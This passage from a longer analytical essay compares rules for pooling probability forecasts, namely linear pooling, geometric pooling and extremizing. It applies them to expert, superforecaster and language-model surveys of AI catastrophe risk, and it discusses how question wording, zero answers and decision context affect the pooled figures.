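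The learned rules differ slightly from the averages discussed so far because their weights needn't add up to one. In linear pooling, weights of 0.4 and 0.4 would turn two forecasts of 50% into 40%. Linear pooling can therefore correct a general tendency to overestimate, whereas changing the total weight on the log-odds only moves forecasts towards or away from 50%. This may explain some of linear pooling's lead. Peng and colleagues also chose the weights to minimise the Brier score, the score that linear pooling matches.

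*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) considers how to combine five runs of the same AI forecaster. The mean's Brier score can't be worse than the average Brier score of the five runs, but there is no similar guarantee that averaging the log-odds would beat the mean. Averaging the log-odds is less affected by a failed run that returns 50% by default. If the other four runs return 95%, the failure lowers the mean by nine percentage points but lowers the log-odds average by only four. People who say 50% because they have no idea would have a similar effect on an estimate of AI risk. If nine people say 1% and one says 50%, the mean is 5.9%, while averaging the log-odds gives 1.6%.

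### Why averages are too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that averaging different calibrated forecasts gives an uncalibrated one. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. The average is underconfident, meaning it isn't extreme enough.

Suppose half of all events in some category happen, and two calibrated forecasters with independent evidence each say either 80% or 20%. When both say 80%, their combined evidence gives odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so the event happens 94% of the time, but averaging their forecasts gives only 80%.

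The proof for two forecasters is short. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let m be the average of the forecasts p₁ and p₂. Since the first forecaster is calibrated, E[yp₁] = E[p₁²], and the same is true of the second. The expected value of ym is therefore the average of E[p₁²] and E[p₂²]. If m were calibrated too, this would equal E[m²]. But

(p₁² + p₂²)/2 − m² = (p₁ − p₂)²/4

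which is positive whenever the forecasters disagree, so E[ym] is greater than E[m²]. Overall, events happen more often than m implies when m is high, and less often when m is low.

"High" and "low" here are relative to how often such events happen, not to 50%. If the usual rate is one in 1,000, a pooled forecast of 5% is high, and underconfidence suggests that it should be higher still.

*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes an extension of the theorem to every rule whose result stays strictly within the range of the individual forecasts. Geometric pooling is such a rule, so it is also underconfident when the forecasters are calibrated. Neither this theorem nor the earlier one about two trusted experts applies to a planner who thinks only one of two threat models is right, because that planner doesn't regard both experts as calibrated.

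### Extremizing

Extremizing means multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor above one, which moves the result away from 50%. In the example above, a factor of two turns 80% into 94%, the correct answer. The right factor depends on how much evidence the forecasters share and how well they interpret it. Tammet and colleagues consider two forecasters who have independent evidence and a prior of 50%, but who both exaggerate their log-odds by a factor of k. The planner should then multiply the average log-odds by 2/k. Geometric pooling is therefore already correct when k is 2, and the planner should move the result towards 50% when k is larger.

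A planner can estimate the factor from past questions, but the estimate may not hold for new ones. In the data Satopää and colleagues used, the best factor was between 1.2 and 3.9. Applying a factor of 2.5 to the Metaculus questions worsened the logarithmic score of equal-weight geometric pooling from 0.409 to about 0.430. The reader who ran that comparison also observed that, by the site's own measure, Metaculus forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards. A factor that corrected the older forecasts would make the newer ones too extreme.

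Neyman and Roughgarden have derived a factor that doesn't depend on past data. They imagine an adversary who knows the planner's rule and chooses what each expert knows so as to make the rule do as badly as possible. For n experts, the best factor is

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

This is 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, for large groups.

The result assumes that the experts' information has diminishing returns, so that each additional expert reveals less than the one before. This is false in the earlier card game, where neither player's card settles the question but the two together do. The planner must also know the prior the experts shared, because the rule moves the pooled estimate away from that prior rather than from 50%:

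pooled log-odds = L + d(m − L)

Here L is the log-odds of the prior and m is now the average of the experts' log-odds. For reports of 10% and 0.1%, geometric pooling gives 1.04%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.29 lowers this to 0.28% if the prior was 50%, but raises it to 2.1% if the prior was 0.1%. An office that extremizes away from 50% out of habit could therefore adjust its estimate of AI risk in the wrong direction.

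The proof covers estimates of a quantity, judged by squared error. Sevilla applied the factor to log-odds without a proof that the result still holds there. Neyman had doubts about this step and recommended choosing the factor from data. The table shows how the factor performed in Sevilla's test on 899 Metaculus questions, which gave more weight to recent forecasts.

| Method | Brier | Logarithmic |
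|---|---|---|
| Always 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes" | 0.230 | 0.652 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric, Neyman's factor and a 50% prior | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Geometric, Neyman's factor and a 36% prior | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Neyman's factor did about as well as the best factor chosen in hindsight. Replacing the 50% prior with 36% improved both scores, which supports extremizing away from the base rate rather than from 50%. But nobody could have known the exact base rate before the questions resolved.

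### Does geometric pooling win only because it is more extreme?

Alex Mennen, who defends linear pooling, argues that these tests don't show that averaging log-odds is better in itself. Averaging log-odds usually gives a more extreme result than averaging probabilities, and the forecasters in the tests were underconfident as a group, so any rule that moved their forecasts towards 0 or 1 would have scored well. Mennen predicted that averaging log-odds would no longer beat averaging probabilities if each method used its own best extremizing factor.

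The table largely supports Mennen. Before extremizing, geometric pooling leads the mean by 0.022 on the logarithmic score and 0.006 on the Brier score. With the best extremizing factor for each, its lead shrinks to 0.005 and 0.001. More than three quarters of its advantage on both scores therefore came from its more extreme forecasts. The small remaining lead might not hold on new questions, because Sevilla chose both factors using the same questions used to compute the scores.

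In the simulation described earlier, calibrated experts observe the same process at different times, and averaging their log-odds beat averaging their probabilities. Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem covers calibrated experts however much their information overlaps, so the mean probability was underconfident here too. Geometric pooling may therefore have won for the same reason as on Metaculus, although the simulation's author argued that extremizing would make no sense in this case because the experts' information overlaps as much as possible.

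### What carries over to AI catastrophe

Most of these questions resolved within months or a few years and received moderate probabilities from forecasters who could learn from their track records. More than a third of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes". Sevilla simulated panels of ten forecasters and found that when most forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric pool usually differ by less than three percentage points. Much of the evidence therefore comes from questions on which the choice of rule hardly matters, whereas the mean of 10% and 0.1% is almost five times their geometric pool.

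The Metaculus comparison also used only forecasts between 1% and 99%, so it can't show whether geometric pooling gives too much influence to a forecast as low as a sceptic's 0.1%.

Giving one forecast too much influence can make the pooled forecast score much worse. In Toby Ord's example of the two surveyors, geometric pooling put the chance of collapse at about 1 in 3 million and the mean put it at 25%. If the flat did collapse, geometric pooling would get a logarithmic score of 15.0 and the mean would get 1.4, where lower is better. On the 847 Metaculus questions, geometric pooling with equal weights beat the mean by an average of 0.029 per question. At that rate, it would take about 470 questions to offset the difference in scores from this one collapse.

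In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden use a similar example to show that no method is guaranteed to learn good weights for geometric pooling under the logarithmic score if the experts may be badly miscalibrated. They prove that learning is possible if the experts are calibrated, because a calibrated expert who gives an outcome a one-in-a-trillion chance is almost never wrong. A planner has no way to check whether experts on AI catastrophe are calibrated.

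Even a perfect record of past outcomes would be weak evidence about which pooled estimate is better. The absence of a catastrophe would favour the geometric pool's 1.04% over the mean's 5.05% by a factor of only 0.9896/0.9495, or about 1.04. It would take more than 70 independent questions of this kind, all resolving "no", to favour the lower estimate by 20 to one.

### Accuracy on near-term questions

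Planners could try to avoid this problem by giving more weight to people who forecast nearer events well. According to Hanea and colleagues, the evidence that such weights improve forecasts comes from estimates of measurable quantities, and measuring how well someone assigns probabilities to events takes many more questions.

The best direct evidence on AI risk comes from *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute's full report on the 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament. The correlations mentioned earlier, between accuracy on these questions and long-term risk forecasts, were near zero, and none was statistically significant. If there is really no relationship, weighting participants by near-term accuracy would change the pooled risk only by chance. It would also make the pooled estimate less stable, because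 fewer people would have most of the weight.

This doesn't show that the high and low estimates are equally good. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for part of each participant's score, which tends to hide any real correlation between accuracy and risk estimates. Even if the most accurate participants had given lower risk estimates, a planner would still need a reason to think that skill at predicting renewable energy costs or benchmark scores carries over to predicting catastrophe.

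The mix of questions also affects who looks accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions favor people who expect the world to carry on as before, and whether it will is part of what the two sides dispute about AI.

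On AI progress, the same expectation did badly. On four questions about performance on the International Mathematical Olympiad and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and the domain experts 24.6%. If we start with equal weights, treat each group as a single forecaster and count the four results as independent evidence, the earlier reweighting formula gives the domain experts 98% of the weight. If we instead assume the four results reflect one underlying surprise and count them as a single result of typical strength, the figure is 74%. Using every resolved question, however, would keep the two groups' weights nearly equal.

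Pooling forecasts affected accuracy more than choosing between groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, while the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If the two groups start with equal weights, a "yes" would raise the domain experts' weight to 90%, while a "no" would lower it only to 48%.

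## What each rule gives on surveys of AI risk

Most surveys of AI risk publish a median, a mean or both, which isn't enough to calculate the result of another pooling rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is an exception because its individual forecasts are public. It ran from June to October, before the release of ChatGPT, so the forecasts are historical, but they still show how much the choice of rule matters on a real question about AI catastrophe.

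### 163 forecasts from 2022

Hadshar describes the tournament's design in a summary written with the Institute. Participants moved through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons as they worked in teams. The organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's long-range forecasts and gave prizes for good reasoning. They defined extinction as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the medians for superforecasters and for AI experts.

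| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The two groups' medians differ by a factor of 200 for 2030 but only 8 for 2100. Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive seems to explain little of the gap for 2100. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median was still six times as high.

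Individual forecasts vary much more than the medians do. Vasco Grilo's *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* analyses 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100. Seven people said exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%, and the highest was about 92%.

Grilo converted each forecast into a constant annual risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. If T is the total risk, the annual risk is 1 − (1 − T)^(1/78). The next table shows the pooled annual risks without the seven zeros, and the total risk each implies over the whole period.

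| | Annual risk | Compounded over 78 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Geometric pool | 0.00548% | 0.43% |

The annual mean is 22 times the geometric pool. Grilo concludes that optimism or pessimism matters much more than the choice of rule, because the annual risk at the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the risk at the 5th. Forecasters do differ that much, but a planner who wants to use all their forecasts doesn't have to pick one, so the factor of 22 between the rules is still a large difference for that planner.

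### Averaging annual risks

Grilo averaged annual risks rather than totals, so the 8.9% is not the average of the forecasts. Suppose one forecaster puts extinction by 2100 at 90% and another at 0.1%. The average of the two forecasts is 45%. The corresponding annual risks are 2.9% and 0.0013%, which average 1.45%, and compounding this over 78 years gives 68%.

The second calculation is wrong because it holds the annual risk at 1.45% throughout. Under the earlier reweighting formula, the weight on the pessimist should fall each year that humanity survives, from 50% at the start to 9% at the end of 2100, and the pooled annual risk should fall with it.

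Grilo's figures limit the average total to between about 3.5% and 8.9%. The highest annual forecast, 3.19%, gives a total of 92%, which is 29 times as large. The multiple is larger for lower forecasts, approaching 78, so the average total must be at least 29 times the average annual forecast of 0.120%. Finding the exact figure requires the individual forecasts.

The other two rules are much less sensitive to the conversion. The conversion keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the median forecaster doesn't change. Small annual risks are almost exactly the totals divided by 78, so geometric pooling of the totals gives about 0.45% instead of 0.43%. On totals, the mean is between 8 and 20 times the geometric pool.

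### The seven zeros and the mix of groups

Six of the seven zeros came from superforecasters. Including the zeros would lower the annual mean only from 0.120% to 0.115%, but it would make the geometric pool zero. Grilo left them out because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, and supposes that the forecasters who gave them meant an extremely low risk.

Leaving out the seven people out of 163 who answered zero may remove some of the most optimistic people from the pool. Replacing each zero with one in a million for the whole period lowers the geometric pool from 0.43% to 0.30%. Replacing each with one in 100 billion, the lowest figure anyone else gave, lowers it to 0.18%, less than half the original result.

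If every individual gets equal weight, each group's weight again depends on how many of its members took part. Of the 163 forecasts, 88 came from superforecasters (54% of the weight), 29 from AI experts (18%), and 46 from specialists in other fields (28%).

Treating each group's median as a single forecast shows the effect. With equal weights on 0.38% and 3%, linear pooling gives 1.7% and geometric pooling gives 1.1%. With weights in proportion to 88 and 29, the results are 1.0% and 0.6%. So changing the mix of groups matters about as much here as changing the rule.

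As with extinction from all causes, the people who best predicted the others' forecasts gave lower figures. Among the top fifth of these predictors, Hadshar reports median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five AI experts. Superforecasters predicted others' forecasts better than the experts did only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group and have often discussed forecasts together, so their advantage may be weak evidence that they know more about AI.

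### Newer surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, ran another wave in 2024, but the results had not appeared by October 2025. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a similar question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

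| Sample | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% | Not given |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% | Not given |

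The rows differ in who answered, when, and which event they had in mind, so they don't show a trend. None includes a geometric pool.

Grace and colleagues report both the median and the mean probability of catastrophe, but they used linear pooling to forecast when AI will reach various milestones. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions. The result was a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Averaging whole distributions preserves the views of people who expect very early dates, even if most respondents disagree.

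The geometric pool of the researchers' answers about catastrophe is zero, again because some of the answers were zero. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%, so at least one researcher in 20 said zero. The individual answers are public, and anyone can replace the zeros and recalculate, but the result depends on the value they choose. If exactly 5% of the researchers said zero, replacing their answers with one in 1,000 rather than one in a million would raise the pooled odds by 41%.

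Many of those zeros may be rounded. In an *FAQ* about the survey's methods, Grace suspects that tiny fractions of a percent would better represent many of the 0% and 1% answers, and notes that this would not change the median and would hardly change the mean. Both points seem right, and they are good reasons to report the median and mean. They are also reasons to distrust a geometric pool of the same data, because its value would depend on fractions of a percent that respondents never wrote down.

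The choice of rule matters much less for the safety leaders, because none of them considered the risk negligible. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%. Together with the mean, these figures put the geometric pool at roughly 25% to 35%, so it can't be far from the median or the mean. The organisers invited people who already work on existential risk, and the published data cover only those who agreed to share their answers. The narrow gap between the rules is therefore not evidence that 25% is the right answer for anyone outside the group.

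### Who declines to answer

People who decline a survey get no weight. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took the perspective of people who worry about existential risk. Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part.

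Grace argues that this kind of refusal can't explain the 5% median. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction.

Grace inferred from a very small informal poll that perhaps 10% of non-respondents decline because of their opinions. If that is right, they make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the median for everyone invited would be close to the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which was still 5%, and the mean would fall from 16.2% to 14.8%. The geometric pool would again be the least stable, because many more zeros would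 have to be replaced.

### What a conditional forecast leaves out

LEAP's 2% figure assumes slow AI progress, and its 10% figure assumes rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. To get an overall risk, a planner also needs the probability of each scenario. If these were the only two possibilities and a single expert held both median views, the overall risk would be 2% plus eight percentage points times the probability of rapid progress. A 10% chance of rapid progress would give 2.8%, and a 50% chance would give 6%.

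In an earlier wave of LEAP, experts predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most closely matched the rapid scenario. Their figure was 23%. This is not the missing probability of rapid progress, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and that the rest will choose a slower one, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress little chance. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, a reader pointed out what the question had asked. The Institute has since changed its report to describe the figure as a prediction about the panel's answers.

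Even if the experts gave true probabilities for the scenarios, the medians alone wouldn't be enough to calculate one probability of catastrophe, because the experts who expect rapid progress may also be those who consider it most dangerous. As with the premises in Carlsmith's argument, the planner would have to combine each expert's own answers before averaging across experts.

To estimate how much of the total risk comes from AI, the Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median. This was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Under rapid progress, dividing the median AI risk of 10% by the median total risk of 15% also gives 67%, but the two methods can give different results.

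The LEAP experts gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 70%. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of extinction than AI experts did. The panels and years differ, but the results suggest that people who doubt AI will wipe out humanity don't necessarily doubt that it will do serious harm.

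### Surveys that ask about each threat

Some surveys ask about individual threats instead of a single total. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts about 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The experts took part in a Delphi study, answering over several rounds and seeing how others responded. Their mean probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 on current trajectories was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

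These figures are much higher than LEAP's, whose median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% under rapid progress and 0.08% under slow progress. Much of the difference must come from how each defines catastrophe. MIT's definition includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and harms such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy, while LEAP's requires more than 10% of the world's population to die within five years.

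MIT's averages alone don't give the probability that at least one risk becomes catastrophic. If 18 risks each had a probability of exactly 10%, that probability could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. It would be 85% if the risks were independent, which is unlikely because one AI-assisted attack on a power grid could count as a cyberattack, a failure of AI security and a case of dangerous capabilities.

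One advantage of reporting means is that a planner can add them to get an expected total, which doesn't work with medians. Eighteen risks at 10% or more give an expected total of at least 1.8 catastrophic outcomes, whether or not the risks are independent. The total remains substantial even if people take cost-effective precautions, since five risks stay above 10% and all 24 stay above 5%.

A 2021 survey of existential-risk scenarios instead asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe involving AI had happened and to say which scenario was to blame. The answers are shares of the total risk. Suppose one expert puts the total risk at 20% and blames a takeover for 80% of it, while another puts the total at 0.1% and blames a takeover for 10%. The average share is 45%. But linear pooling gives a total risk of 10.05%, of which takeover makes up 8.005 percentage points, or about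 80%. The second expert's view of the scenarios hardly affects the pooled share, because that expert thinks they are all unlikely.

The 2021 survey also defined an AI catastrophe as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Its designers confirmed that this covered disasters caused by using too little AI as well as too much. One reader objected that these call for opposite remedies, and the designers replied that they wanted to know only what respondents thought would go wrong. Anyone who pools the answers into a figure for planning would have to separate the two kinds of disaster.

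### How much the wording matters

The 2023 researcher survey randomly gave each person one of three versions of its question about extinction.

| Probability of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment from | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

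The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely than the first. Yet its median estimate was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. Random assignment should make the groups similar, and the difference in means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it probably isn't chance. Naming a particular threat model seems to make a catastrophe feel more likely. In 2022, the mean was also higher for loss of control (20.5%) than for the general question (15.7%). No pooling rule can correct this, because each group's answers may look reasonable on their own.

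Another question in the 2023 survey asked respondents to assume that AI will eventually outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, the same as for the earlier question. The mean was 9%, well below the earlier 16.2%, even though this category is broader than extinction and the question takes very capable AI for granted. Having to leave room for the other outcomes may have kept people from giving very high figures.

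Wording also affects forecasts of dates. Some respondents estimated the probability that machines would outperform people at every task by given years, while others estimated the years by which that probability would reach given levels. The 50% point was 34 years away with the first wording and 17 with the second. Grace and colleagues didn't know which was more accurate, so they weighted them equally. In effect, they applied linear pooling to the wordings as well as to the respondents.

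The largest known effect of question format comes from the 2022 tournament's research on the public. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". This difference is far larger than the gap between the mean and the geometric pool of the tournament's own forecasts.

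Grace doubts that the researchers' 5% stands for a tiny risk. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also said 10% or more, and it would be odd if they had all meant minuscule risks. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers similar to or slightly higher than the rest, although they had presumably come across other unlikely events. Grace adds that, as far as she knows, only one study has found the effect, and that the lower answers may not be more accurate.

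These are good arguments against dividing the researchers' median by a million, but they don't show how much the format would change answers near zero, which have the most influence on a geometric pool. Until someone repeats the experiment with AI researchers, a planner should be suspicious of a geometric pool of percentage answers.

Answer options can matter as much as the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) adapted the first of the three questions for people attending a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, spoke about a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

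These medians are much higher than the researchers' 5%, but Kestin and Soares point to several reasons for the gap besides a real difference of opinion. The audience had chosen to attend the talk, and more than two years had passed since the researcher survey. Respondents were also asked to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers are conditional on nobody stepping in.

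The respondents also chose from seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint, so anyone in the lowest range counted as 2.5%. This works well enough for a mean, but it means no geometric pool could fall below 2.5%, even if every respondent thought the risk was one in a billion.

Broader definitions can also produce high figures. In another 2021 survey, 44 people working on long-term AI risk gave a median probability of 30% that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what their deployers intended. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* said the survey's estimates were notably higher than several others, including Carlsmith's, but warned that most such estimates aren't directly comparable. Some of the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 disagreed about what their question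 covered. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and another wouldn't have counted disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future.

When a separate survey asked AI researchers an open question about the one thing that worried them most about AI, only 3% prioritised existential risk. This is consistent with a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, because a person can consider extinction possible and still worry more about misinformation or job losses. A pooled probability is therefore a poor guide to how experts rank AI's dangers.

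### Agreement among 241 language models

On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the researcher survey, word for word. Each model answered five times at every available reasoning setting. At default settings, the median across models was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 among the researchers.

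These closely clustered answers are probably not 241 separate judgements, so pooling them is harder than it looks. The models learned from much of the same text, which may have included the survey question and its published results. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, further shaped by how developers align their models.

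Counting the answers as independent evidence would give absurd results. If the models had all started from a probability of 1% and moved to 10% on separate evidence, combining three of them would give 93%, and combining all 241 would make catastrophe almost certain. If their evidence had a correlation of 0.9, all 241 would be equivalent to 1.1 independent experts under the earlier formula for overlapping evidence.

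The models' answers also mostly agreed on the threat model. The options for the most likely primary cause were malicious use, competitive pressure, organisational failures and loss of control, and 88% of the answers named loss of control. The answers may therefore share that threat model's mistakes, as the answers of experts who share a threat model may.

Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) to 13.2% for models priced at $16. Newer models' estimates were closer to one another but not higher on average. These two findings might suggest that the estimates draw on more than what people have published, but price is an imperfect measure of capability, and newer models may simply share more training data or similar alignment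 methods. Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates, though it raised the upper end of the ranges they gave as plausible.

Kauk suggests testing whether the models still give these estimates when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If they did, there would be more reason to count the models' answers as new evidence. For now, a planner who pools the models' answers with those of the 2023 researchers may be counting some of those researchers twice.

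## What the pooled number is for and the case against having one

Toby Ord argues that the right way to combine estimates depends on what the result is for. Suppose someone can choose between a sure prize worth 10 and a gamble that pays 500 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. One expert puts the chance of the event at 10% and another at 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.05%, so the gamble is worth about 25 and is better than the sure prize. Averaging the log-odds instead gives about 1%, which makes the gamble worth only about 5, less than the sure prize.

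Ord thinks the gamble is the better choice, and lowers the second estimate to one in a billion to show why. The average hardly changes, but the geometric pool falls to about one in 95,000. At those odds, the gamble would be worth less than 10 even with a prize of 500,000. Ord finds it crazy to pass up a prize that large when one of two experts gives it a 10% chance.

### An institution that lasts 20 years or 505

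In Ord's other example, one expert puts an institution's annual risk of failure at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and the value of a decision is proportional to how long the institution lasts. If the annual risk is a constant p, the institution's expected lifespan is 1/p years.

| Method | Expected life |
|---|---|
| Average the annual risks (5.05%) | 20 years |
| Pool the annual risks geometrically (about 1%) | 100 years |
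| Average the two expected lives (10 and 1,000 years) | 505 years |

Ord prefers 505 years, which corresponds to an annual risk of 0.198%, the harmonic mean of the two estimates. Someone else in the discussion found the general pattern. Suppose one of the experts is right, each is equally likely to be, and the value of an option is some function f(p) of the true probability. The single probability that gives the correct expected value is then

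p* = f⁻¹( [f(p₁) + f(p₂)] / 2 )

For the gamble, f is proportional to p, so p* is the ordinary mean. For the institution, f is 1/p, so p* is the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is correct only if the value depends on the logarithm of p, and few decisions about catastrophe have that form.

But the planner doesn't need a different belief for each decision. The 20-year figure rests on the same mistake as compounding an average annual extinction risk, because the calculation never shifts weight to the 0.1% expert as the institution survives. If the planner keeps both estimates and weights them equally at the start, the chance of failure in the first year is 5.05%, the chance of surviving 50 years is 48%, and the expected life is 505 years. With a constant annual risk of 5.05%, the chance of surviving 50 years would be only 7.5%.

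Jaime Sevilla objected to averaging the expected lives because each expert's forecast covers the chance of failure in every future year, and reducing it to an expected life loses information. He would pool the whole forecasts first and then calculate the expected life. This also gives 505 years with linear pooling, but geometric pooling gives 19 years, compared with about 100 from pooling the annual risks geometrically. Sevilla found a similar mismatch and considered it a strong argument against the geometric mean.

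He also argued that the ideal pooled probability is the supra-Bayesian one, which can't depend on the decision being made. On this view, the spread of the estimates matters mainly because it shows how much new information might change the planner's probability. Ord agreed that reducing the estimates to one average loses information, and thought an ideal method would use the whole distribution.

### One alarmed expert

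Linear pooling has another advantage when people share values. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three donors who agree about what makes an outcome good but give different probabilities. A charity's expected value under a linear pool is the weighted average of the donors' expected values for it. So if all three prefer one charity to another, that charity also has the higher expected value under the pool.

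Geometric pooling can lead a planner to reject a measure that every expert supports. In the earlier example with two routes to catastrophe, both experts put the total risk at 20.1%, but the geometric pool over three outcomes gave 3.4%. Suppose a measure would remove the whole risk at a cost equal to a tenth of the damage from a catastrophe. Both experts would pay for it, but a planner using the geometric pool would refuse.

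Linear pooling can let one alarmed expert determine almost the entire estimate. If 99 experts put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion and the hundredth puts it at 10%, the pooled probability with equal weights is just over 0.1%. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, that is a million expected deaths, enough to justify almost any precaution. Ten such dangers, each with its own alarmed expert, would add up to about 1%.

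One reader replied to Ord that good forecasters would almost never disagree this much unless one of them had decisive information, and that a tiny estimate should get a lot of weight if the person who gave it would bet heavily on it. Ord answered that scientific experts often calculate a one-in-a-trillion probability from a model and report it as their own, without allowing for errors in the model. Both situations occur, and equal weights are a poor response when one forecaster has decisive information. Giving the alarmed expert a weight of 1% means assigning a 1% chance that this expert's threat model is right, and a planner should be willing to defend that figure before spending money based on it.

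### Keeping the whole distribution

Bates would rather show the full spread of estimates than any average, arguing that "means are misleading". Whether the spread should change a decision depends on what the planner can find out. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100, and a measure costing 2 would halve its probability. In each row of the table, the overall risk is 10%.

| What the risk might be | Net benefit of acting now | Net benefit of finding out first |
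|---|---|---|
| 10% for certain | 3 | 3 |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 3 | 3.75 |
| 0.1% (nine chances in ten) or 99.1% (one in ten) | 3 | 4.76 |

A planner who has to act now needs only the mean, and should buy the measure in all three cases. A planner who can learn the true risk first would skip the measure if the risk turned out to be low. Research is therefore worth up to 0.75 in the second case and 1.76 in the third, but nothing in the first.

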